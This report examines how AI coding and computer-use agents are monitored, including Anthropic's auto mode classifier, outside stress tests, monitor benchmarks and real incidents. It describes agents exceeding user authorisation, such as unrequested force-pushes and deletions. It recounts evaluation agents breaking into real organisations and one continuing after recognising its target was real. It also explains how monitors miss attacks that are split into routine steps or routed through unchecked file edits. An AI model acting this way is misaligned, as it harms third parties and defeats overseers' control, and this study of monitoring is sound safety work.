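Suppose the developer of the online shop asks an agent to remove some old test orders. The agent can read the shop's code and edit its settings without any check. If it then proposes `rm -rf /srv/shop/orders`, the command goes to the classifier.

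The classifier is a language model with a long prompt. In the version Anthropic describes, the model is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt requires it to judge what an action would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A short list of exceptions allows routine steps, such as installing packages the project already lists.

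Finally, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action. Under its prompt, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. So "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction to make the fix.

### What the classifier reads

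The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's other writing and all the tool results.

Auto mode removes the agent's writing from the classifier's input because an agent that mistakes a folder's contents for test data could otherwise lead the classifier to make the same mistake. It also removes tool results to keep injected instructions away from the classifier. A separate scan checks what the agent reads.

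Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on real cases of overreach when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results as well. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that tool results often contain the facts needed to judge whether an action is authorised. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a list and cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether that job was on the list or the agent made it up. In the shop example, a folder listing might show that the orders are real, but the classifier never receives it.

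Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing context. According to its August post, the classifier now gets the current state of the code project before a command that could discard unsaved work. Claude Code also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. These facts don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a classifier that watched only the subagent would treat them as permission. Auto mode checks the instructions before the handover, while it can still compare them with what the real user said. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results come back. If it flags a problem in this review, it adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

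### Two stages, and what follows a denial

In stage one, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, stage two gives the same model the same text, but changes the final instruction to ask for careful reasoning before a decision. The system stops the action only if stage two also blocks it. Because the two prompts are almost identical, the system can reuse most of the computation from stage one.

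The agent receives each denial as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of trying to get around the block. In the shop example, the agent might list the orders and ask the developer which ones to delete. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If there is no interface for asking the user, Claude Code ends the process.

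This is milder than ending the session at the first flag, and it makes false alarms much easier to tolerate. It also gives an overeager agent several chances to find a version of the action that the classifier will allow.

### Anthropic's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported results on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
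| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also let through about one in nine of the real cases of overreach that stage one had caught. Anthropic accepted this because users would soon go back to skipping the checks if a classifier wrongly stopped one harmless action in 12. Even at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, the classifier may well block a harmless action during a long task. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier. If they do, the false positive rate among the actions the classifier checks is higher.

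The 17 percent is much less certain than the 0.4 percent, because nine misses in 52 cases give a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 30 percent. The sample is small because each case had to arise in a real session and be noticed, either by an employee who denied the action or in a later review. Overreach that nobody noticed isn't in the sample, and it may also be harder for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic also used these cases to tune stage one, so performance on new cases could be worse.

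The classifier did better on the artificial leaks, although many of them were disguised. Sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong under almost any instruction, whereas identifying overreach requires working out exactly what the user wanted.

### Reading too much consent into a request

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code). The agent tried to force-push, which replaces the history of the shared code with its own version. The user had never mentioned force-pushing, but the classifier treated the request as permission. It made a similar mistake when a user approved one action and the agent then tried another like it.

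Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is difficult because people rarely spell out everything they are willing to allow. Some users who ask for a clean pull request want a force-push, and a classifier that required explicit permission for every command would block a lot of their work. The classifier therefore has to estimate how much a vague request allows, as the agent has already done.

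*Ajar* (2026), an outside test of several defences for agents, also indicates that auto mode's decisions depend a lot on the user's words. The researchers told the agent which tool call to make and recorded whether auto mode allowed it. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but allowed all of them when it was in the user's message.

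That is reasonable for a check against overreach, since it is up to the user to authorise actions. It also means auto mode does little against misuse, where the user has asked for the harm. The one exception is sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which Anthropic says the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. But a user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. To stop deliberate misuse, the provider needs classifiers that the user can't switch off.

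### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic acknowledges that a 17 percent miss rate is an improvement only for some users. It is far better than skipping all checks but arguably worse than reading every command carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people read commands.

The study used 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, who worked on code in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt didn't run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

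The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two blocked the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

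Testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Developers working on their own code may do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose and didn't know the project well. The shop's developer knows where the customers' orders are and might be alarmed by a command that a stranger would approve. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the 97 percent approval rate suggests that ordinary users don't examine every prompt either. Even if developers caught five times as many dangerous commands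 as the testers did, they would catch 68 percent, still well below auto mode.

A more serious limitation is that the study used only clearly dangerous commands. Real overreach tends to look like a sensible next step, which is where the classifier makes its typical mistake and where knowledge of the project should help a person most. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would also have beaten the testers.

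Anthropic made a second comparison using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

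However, users choose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is just as safe. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how common such accidents are in either mode.

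In ordinary work at Gusto, auto mode denied at least one action in about 10 percent of the team's sessions since mid-May 2026, according to Vorwerck. The figure doesn't separate justified denials from false alarms.

### An independent stress test

The least favourable results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They wrote 128 requests that an agent could easily take too far, covering four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files.

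In one example, the user says, "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The environment contains that job and others with similar names that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule determines which jobs the agent may cancel, based on the ticket, the owner and whether the request concerns a development or a production system. The researchers varied how directly the user asked, how many targets the request covered and how risky the environment was. Some requests explicitly named a single target, but the agent could still go too far by acting on nearby ones.

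The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 87 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones (19.8 percent).

| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
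| Actions that the classifier judged | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| All actions | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

More than a third of the misses were file edits. In the task about stored files, for example, the agent often couldn't find the usual command, so it edited a project file that listed what was in storage. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, so all of these edits went through.

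The test environment probably exaggerates this problem, because the list stood in for the storage. With a real storage service, deleting a line from a local list would often have no effect. But Ji and colleagues point out that some teams control live systems through project files, and a later automatic update can then apply a bad edit. Version control may help the team undo the edit, but only after someone notices it. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), a paper on approval systems for coding agents, used a newer version of Claude Code that still exempted project files.

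The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised actions it did judge, which the file edits don't explain. Two of the tasks closely resemble Anthropic's examples of actions auto mode should block. In one example, an agent responds to "cancel my job" by picking the job with the most similar name. In the stress test, auto mode allowed 17 of 32 unauthorised cancellations, and only two of those were file edits. In the other example, an agent deletes too many branches. Auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions in the test.

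Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81 percent with Anthropic's 17 percent. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent went too far, while the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that a small misreading led to a violation. As a result, 56 percent of the actions were unauthorised, far more than one would expect in live traffic. Whether an action was permitted could depend on a few characters in a name or on who owned a job, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that might show this.

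The 81 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use. It is better evidence that the classifier often can't tell a permitted target from a forbidden one nearby. The study covers only four artificial tasks, one model and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Another Claude model labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

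Auto mode also only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7 percent without any permission checks to 32.8 percent. The main improvement was in restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8 to 59.4 percent because the classifier stopped unauthorised restarts in production. The classifier was more cautious in high-risk environments generally, but it also blocked 35 percent of authorised actions there, compared with 9 percent in low-risk environments.

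Vague requests are a realistic problem even if these tasks are artificial. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of maintenance tasks, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or behaviour of a real tool. The agents overstepped their instructions far more often than they completed the work safely. This suggests that auto mode will have plenty of overreach to catch when instructions are vague, though the study tested only the agents and not a permission check.

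### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also worked with outside companies that tried to get harmful actions past auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic studied the attacks that succeeded and improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

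On the attacks Anthropic hadn't had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. So the improvement didn't come only from memorising Apollo's examples. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude is likely to do unprompted, so the miss rate on real overreach could be quite different.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections at Anthropic's request. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even without any permission checks, only 0.09 percent of attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

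Anthropic employees told Willison in the summer that almost everyone at the company used auto mode, and that it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Outside researchers have since reported ways to bypass it.

### OpenAI's checks in Codex and dots

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. It relies more on a sandbox, where the agent can work freely. A separate agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

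In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overreach. Claude Code's classifier caught 83 percent of Anthropic's real cases, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because neither company tested its system on the other's cases. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests from OpenAI employees.

Auto-review also doesn't examine what happens inside the sandbox. The default settings limit the damage by blocking network access and letting the agent change files only in a designated folder, but the agent could still delete valuable work there without a review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model with hidden intentions could make a harmful request look benign.

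At the end of September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously and work across a user's apps. A developer at a keyboard can interrupt an agent that goes too far, but a dot may act while its user is asleep. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before dots act, alongside rules that users can write.

OpenAI's Dots agents need the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. OpenAI therefore doesn't leave consent for these actions to a classifier, and a request to "clean up old orders" would not be enough to authorise a permanent deletion. When Dots look for useful work to do in the background, they can use only tools that read information, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new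 personal agents*, so they can't send messages or change anything in an app.

These restrictions cover actions that are easy to name in advance. Rules are harder to write for a task whose limits change along the way, such as when a user lets a dot contact customers and later tells it to stop. OpenAI tested dots on series of tasks in which their authorisation changed and found some moderate violations but no severe ones, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*.

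## How well monitors detect harmful agents in controlled experiments

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide in advance which tasks are harmful, so they can count how many of them a monitor misses. A provider can only estimate that number from live traffic. However, benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, are somewhat less realistic than live traffic. Half or all of their cases may be harmful, compared with a tiny share of real sessions, and they have no real users trying to finish their work or avoid a ban. Researchers can therefore use a benchmark to learn which kinds of harm a monitor recognises, but not to predict how many of a provider's flags would be correct.

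### CUAHarm

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark of 104 malicious tasks. Fifty-two are computer-use tasks, such as disabling a machine's firewall, deleting its logs or changing the revenue figure in a company document. The other 52 are common malicious prompts, such as a request for a fake news story.

For each task, software restores an isolated virtual machine to a saved state. The agent has the system password and up to 15 steps to complete the task, usually by typing commands that the machine actually executes in a terminal. An automatic check then inspects the machine. For the firewall task, the check runs a command that reports whether the firewall is active, so an agent that only claims to have switched it off gets no credit.

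The latest version of the paper covers nine models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many carried out the tasks even though no one tried to trick them. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90 percent of the computer-use tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 60 percent. On the common malicious prompts, eight of the nine models complied more often as agents than as chatbots. GPT-4o complied 6 percent of the time as a chatbot and 31 percent as an agent, so a provider can't assume that a model that refuses a request in chat will also refuse it as an agent.

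Tian and colleagues then had another language model monitor each agent step by step. They counted a task as detected if the monitor flagged it at any point. The table averages their published detection rates over the nine agents, in percent:

| Monitor | Computer-use tasks, with the agent's reasoning | Computer-use tasks, actions only | Common malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76 | 68 | 94 |
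| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72 | 58 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 65 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 69 | 94 |
| Average | 77 | 65 | 94 |

The first version of the paper, which covered fewer models, reported an average of 72 percent for the computer-use tasks. Newer models have since replaced all the agents and monitors in the study, so 77 percent is not an estimate of how well monitoring works today. The gap between the two kinds of task is more likely to have lasted, because it depends less on the quality of any one model.

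These rates don't measure false positives, because the monitors judged only malicious tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent, and GPT-4o may have outscored newer monitors only because it flagged more readily. Tian and colleagues wrote harmless versions of the 52 computer-use tasks, but used them to study refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of the harmless versions, which suggests that it had refused the originals because they were malicious.

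### Why a command is harder to judge than an answer

A monitor can judge a fake news story mostly from its text, but a command or click is harder to judge because the same action can serve many purposes.

In one CUAHarm task, the agent copies a user's pictures into a folder called "upload", which could be part of a backup or the first step of a theft. A monitor given only the commands classified them as ordinary file management, but one also given the agent's reasoning flagged the task. Clicks are probably even harder to classify than commands, because they don't name the files they affect.

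Access to the agent's reasoning raised the average detection rate from 65 to 77 percent, but two details make the size of the benefit uncertain. The monitors that received the reasoning also received the user's instruction, which in the picture task told the agent to transfer the files "stealthily", a word a real thief wouldn't need to include. When the researchers tested monitors on actions alone, they also left out tasks that the agent had refused immediately. For GPT-5, the published percentages imply that only 23 of the 52 tasks remained, so the detection rates with and without reasoning cover different sets of tasks.

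Reading an agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When an agent set out to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down, the monitor that saw its reasoning mistook the attack for a legitimate stress test, while the monitor that saw only its commands flagged it. Anthropic withholds the agent's writing from auto mode's classifier to avoid such mistakes.

Tian and colleagues also tried Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation. In the first version of their paper, it raised the detection rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 3.9 percentage points, or two more tasks out of 52. In the latest version, they report an improvement of up to 13 percent but still find monitoring unreliable.

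This result is less favourable than Anthropic's account, but the two don't contradict each other. Anthropic's 96 percent figure is the accuracy of the summaries, not of the verdicts. Anthropic also designed the method for accounts with hundreds of exchanges. A CUAHarm task has at most 15 steps, which a monitor can read in full, so a summary adds little. An account with 400 suspicious clicks would be a fairer test, but CUAHarm contains only separate tasks.

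### Harm spread over many steps

Some experiments test whether monitors can detect a harmful task when each of its steps looks harmless on its own. These experiments differ mainly in how much of the history the monitor receives and what it has to judge.

Giving a monitor more of an agent's history doesn't always improve detection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that could see more of the earlier work missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. In another study the paper cites, by Arike and colleagues (2026), monitors often did better when they received less information.

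Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of agents at work. The records include 582 harmful tasks that a user split across 3 to 13 requests, typically seven, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. Other records contain prompt injections. An open model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls, so no agent acted on a real system.

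Most of the monitors were language models that gave each message they judged a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged no more than 10 percent of the harmless records. They measured how many harmful tasks each monitor flagged at all, and how often its first flag came at the right time.

A monitor's first flag counts as timely if it falls within the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one record, the agent decides at message 25 to send an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The window runs between those messages, so a first flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 would be too late.

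The table shows five of the monitors, with Gemma 4 also serving as the monitor. All figures are percentages of harmful records.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Spread-out tasks flagged | First flag in the window | Injections flagged | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; judges the agent's action | 78 | 33 | 82 | 62 |
| Whole conversation; judges the overall intent | 96 | 17 | no usable threshold | none |
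| Whole conversation; judges the agent's current action | 94 | 43 | 99.7 | 95 |
| Passages that a first model picks out; a second model scores them | 93 | 50 | 99.5 | 90 |
| User messages and tool results only; judges the likelihood of a harmful goal | 94 | 14 | no usable threshold | none |

Even the monitor that read one message at a time caught 78 percent of the spread-out tasks. Many of the tasks must therefore include at least one step that looks suspicious on its own, such as the email in the example. A click farm might never produce such a step, so the benchmark doesn't show how well these monitors would detect a click farm.

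The monitor was better at telling successful injections from harmless ones when it judged the agent's current action instead of the overall intent. Every injection record contains the attacker's instruction, even when the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task, so a monitor that looks for malicious content finds it in both harmful and harmless records. When the monitor judged overall intent, its false positive rate was at least 63 percent at every threshold. When the researchers told it to judge the current action, it caught nearly every successful injection within the 10 percent limit on false positives.

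The monitors timed their flags poorly on the spread-out tasks, almost entirely because they flagged too early. An early flag is less serious than a late one, which comes after the data has gone. In 20 of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, the conversation already contained something harmful. Most of these flags fell on preparatory steps, so a low timing score doesn't mean that the harm went undetected. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points.

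An early flag based on preparatory steps may justify closer monitoring, but it is weak grounds for closing an account, because the user might stop or the model might refuse the harmful request when it comes.

Pramod and colleagues tested that last case with records in which the agent works on a harmful task up to a certain point and then refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the records with most of the models. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. That is right for a monitor of overreach, but a provider looking for misuse might want to know that a user had asked for something harmful, even if the agent refused.

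The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each measure on the same records they used for the results. When they set Gemma's thresholds on separate data, the share of timely flags on spread-out tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Another language model chose the start of the window, and in a check of 40 records, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5 percent of the time.

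The 10 percent limit on false flags is far too generous for a large provider, since it would allow about 100,000 of them in a million sessions. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark don't show how well a monitor would resist someone trying to evade it.

### Harmless requests on harmful topics

An agent can refuse a harmful request in writing and still act on it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven fairly small open models a tool for fetching web pages, then sent them harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. In 33.6 percent of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused the request in writing. A monitor that read only the written reply would have passed these cases as safe.

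The researchers also tested whether a probe on the model's activations could flag harmful calls before they ran. They trained one probe for each of six models, using harmful requests that had led to a call and neutral versions of those requests with the harmful topic or action removed. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the probes caught between 75.5 and 98.4 percent of the harmful calls, depending on the model.

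In a harder follow-up test, GPT-4o rewrote each of the 296 harmful requests as a harmless one on the same topic, for instance with a protective or educational purpose. As an invented example, a request to write a phishing email would become a request to explain how to recognise one. The probes, with their thresholds unchanged, flagged 91 to 100 percent of the harmless requests.

The training data probably caused this. None of the neutral examples mentioned a harmful topic, so a probe could separate the two groups by topic without learning what the user wanted done. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because at a 5 percent false positive rate on the harder test, the original probes caught 19 to 86 percent of the harmful calls.

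Retraining solved the problem, at least in this experiment. After the researchers added the harmless look-alikes to the training data, the probes caught at least 98.4 percent of harmful calls at the same false positive rate. But a simple classifier using only short strings of characters from the request did about as well, so the activations added nothing beyond what was in the text. This result also suggests that the look-alikes may have been easy to recognise by their wording, since one model wrote them all to the same instructions.

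Nawal and colleagues say the result doesn't show that such monitors are ready for use. A language model wrote the harmless requests, all the requests followed fixed templates, and each classifier worked with only one model. The tool could only read pages, so the experiment didn't cover payments, messages or commands that change something. They advise anyone who deploys such a monitor to measure false positives on traffic from the field it covers. A cybersecurity monitor, for example, would be tested on the ordinary work of people who defend systems.

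Like the stress test of auto mode, hard cases like these are better for finding what a monitor misses than for estimating its average error.

### The Parallax test

A classifier can also make mistakes because it was built for a different kind of text. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a security system that checks an agent's actions before they run, and tests an implementation. Fokou first tried the attacks on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the models refused to propose any of the harmful actions. For the main test, Fokou therefore left out the model and sent tool calls straight to the checks, as if an attacker had already taken control of the agent.

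The system applies fixed rules first. It then uses a list of dangerous patterns and a trained classifier, and it blocks an action if either is confident that the action is harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 judges some of the remaining actions, with no access to the conversation, and can refer a case to a person. Fokou tested two settings on 280 attacks and 50 ordinary actions, such as installing packages, writing files and sending email:

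| Setting | Attacks blocked | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The trained classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. It was trained on about 16,000 text samples from a public prompt-injection dataset, and was 98.8 percent accurate on other samples from that dataset. In the test, it classified the contents of tool calls, and it labelled harmless files and emails as injections with a confidence of 1.00. A cascade that rechecks only uncertain scores, as Google's does, would not have caught these mistakes. Haiku blocked the other four actions, though Fokou notes that it might give a different result on another run.

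The default setting skips the trained classifier for seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, and uses Haiku to classify them instead. This removed the false blocks but missed three attacks. All three were ambiguous actions, such as deleting a temporary file, that Haiku classified as harmless.

These results probably overstate how well the system works. Fokou built it, found gaps in its rules during testing, and closed them before recording the final figures, so the attacks had already helped shape the rules. The absence of false blocks in the default setting is also weak evidence, because the test covered only 50 actions. A system that wrongly blocked 1 percent of ordinary actions would have about a 60 percent chance of making no mistakes in such a test, yet it could still interrupt most long tasks.

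## Incidents that monitoring caught and incidents it missed

Like case reports in medicine, incidents establish that something can happen, but not how often. Each one involves two delays: the time from the harmful action until the provider learns of it, which depends mainly on monitoring, and the time from then until the provider tells the people affected, which depends on the company's decisions.

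### Misuse that Anthropic found

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical indicators with the authorities.

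The second case, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, was an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days working out its extent while banning accounts and notifying victims, and published its findings in November. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people intervening at a handful of decisions. The operators had told Claude that they were doing defensive security tests and had split the attack into tasks that looked routine, so each exchange on its own would have given a classifier little evidence of an attack. Anthropic said it had since improved its classifiers and was developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

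By September 2026, such operations were more common. Anthropic described several cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in which multi-agent systems carried out most stages of an attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026). In one attack on a software company, agents did nearly all the work in about 34 hours and exposed data from about 200 of the company's customers. A review that summarised each account once a week would probably have found that attack only after it was over.

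High volume doesn't guarantee that a campaign will be stopped quickly either. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, who were allegedly copying Claude's abilities. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is over 800 a day per account. Anthropic may have recognised the traffic late, or recognised it early and struggled to keep new accounts out.

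Detection delays in these misuse cases are hard to measure. For the extortion and GTG-1002 campaigns, Anthropic didn't publish the date of the first harmful request or say what raised the first suspicion. It could have been a classifier, an outside report or hierarchical summarisation, which had earlier exposed some advertising spam, so outsiders can't tell which part of the monitoring worked.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, made a related complaint about the GTG-1002 report. It contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could search for in their own logs. It also didn't name the victims, who might have confirmed or disputed the account. Anthropic also corrected a claim about speed, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error doesn't make the campaign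 doubtful, but readers had no data to catch it. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since victims may want privacy and attackers learn from knowing how they were caught. But without those details, the best-known examples of successful monitoring rest almost entirely on the word of the company that did the monitoring.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most consequential case of overreach came to light because the victim noticed it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

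METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A monitor covering this activity could have detected it without a fine judgement about intent, but OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered everything that used tools.

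OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and began searching its records for similar behaviour. Anthropic started its own search. Those searches uncovered most of the overreach now known from 2026, so a large part of the public record exists because one victim noticed an intruder.

### What Anthropic found in its evaluation logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day.

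The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered the possibility that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it.
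- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, but stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic took up to 16 weeks to find them. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The public registry that hosted the malicious package had automatically removed it after about an hour, which limited the damage. However, Anthropic learned of that incident only from its own logs.

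Anthropic's usual misuse monitoring was switched off for these tests, which were meant to measure what the models could do without it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. That is plausible for attacks this blatant, but the criminals and spies in its September report used released Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody noticed sooner. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1 percent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance.

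Anthropic then built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A modified version covers the riskier training environments, where a model might otherwise learn to evade the monitor rather than to behave. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It asked outside testers to give models instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

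A wider search found a fourth incident. The search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its test impossible to complete and tried eight times to leave the task. When it couldn't, it attacked an outsider's machine and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, at least seven months later.

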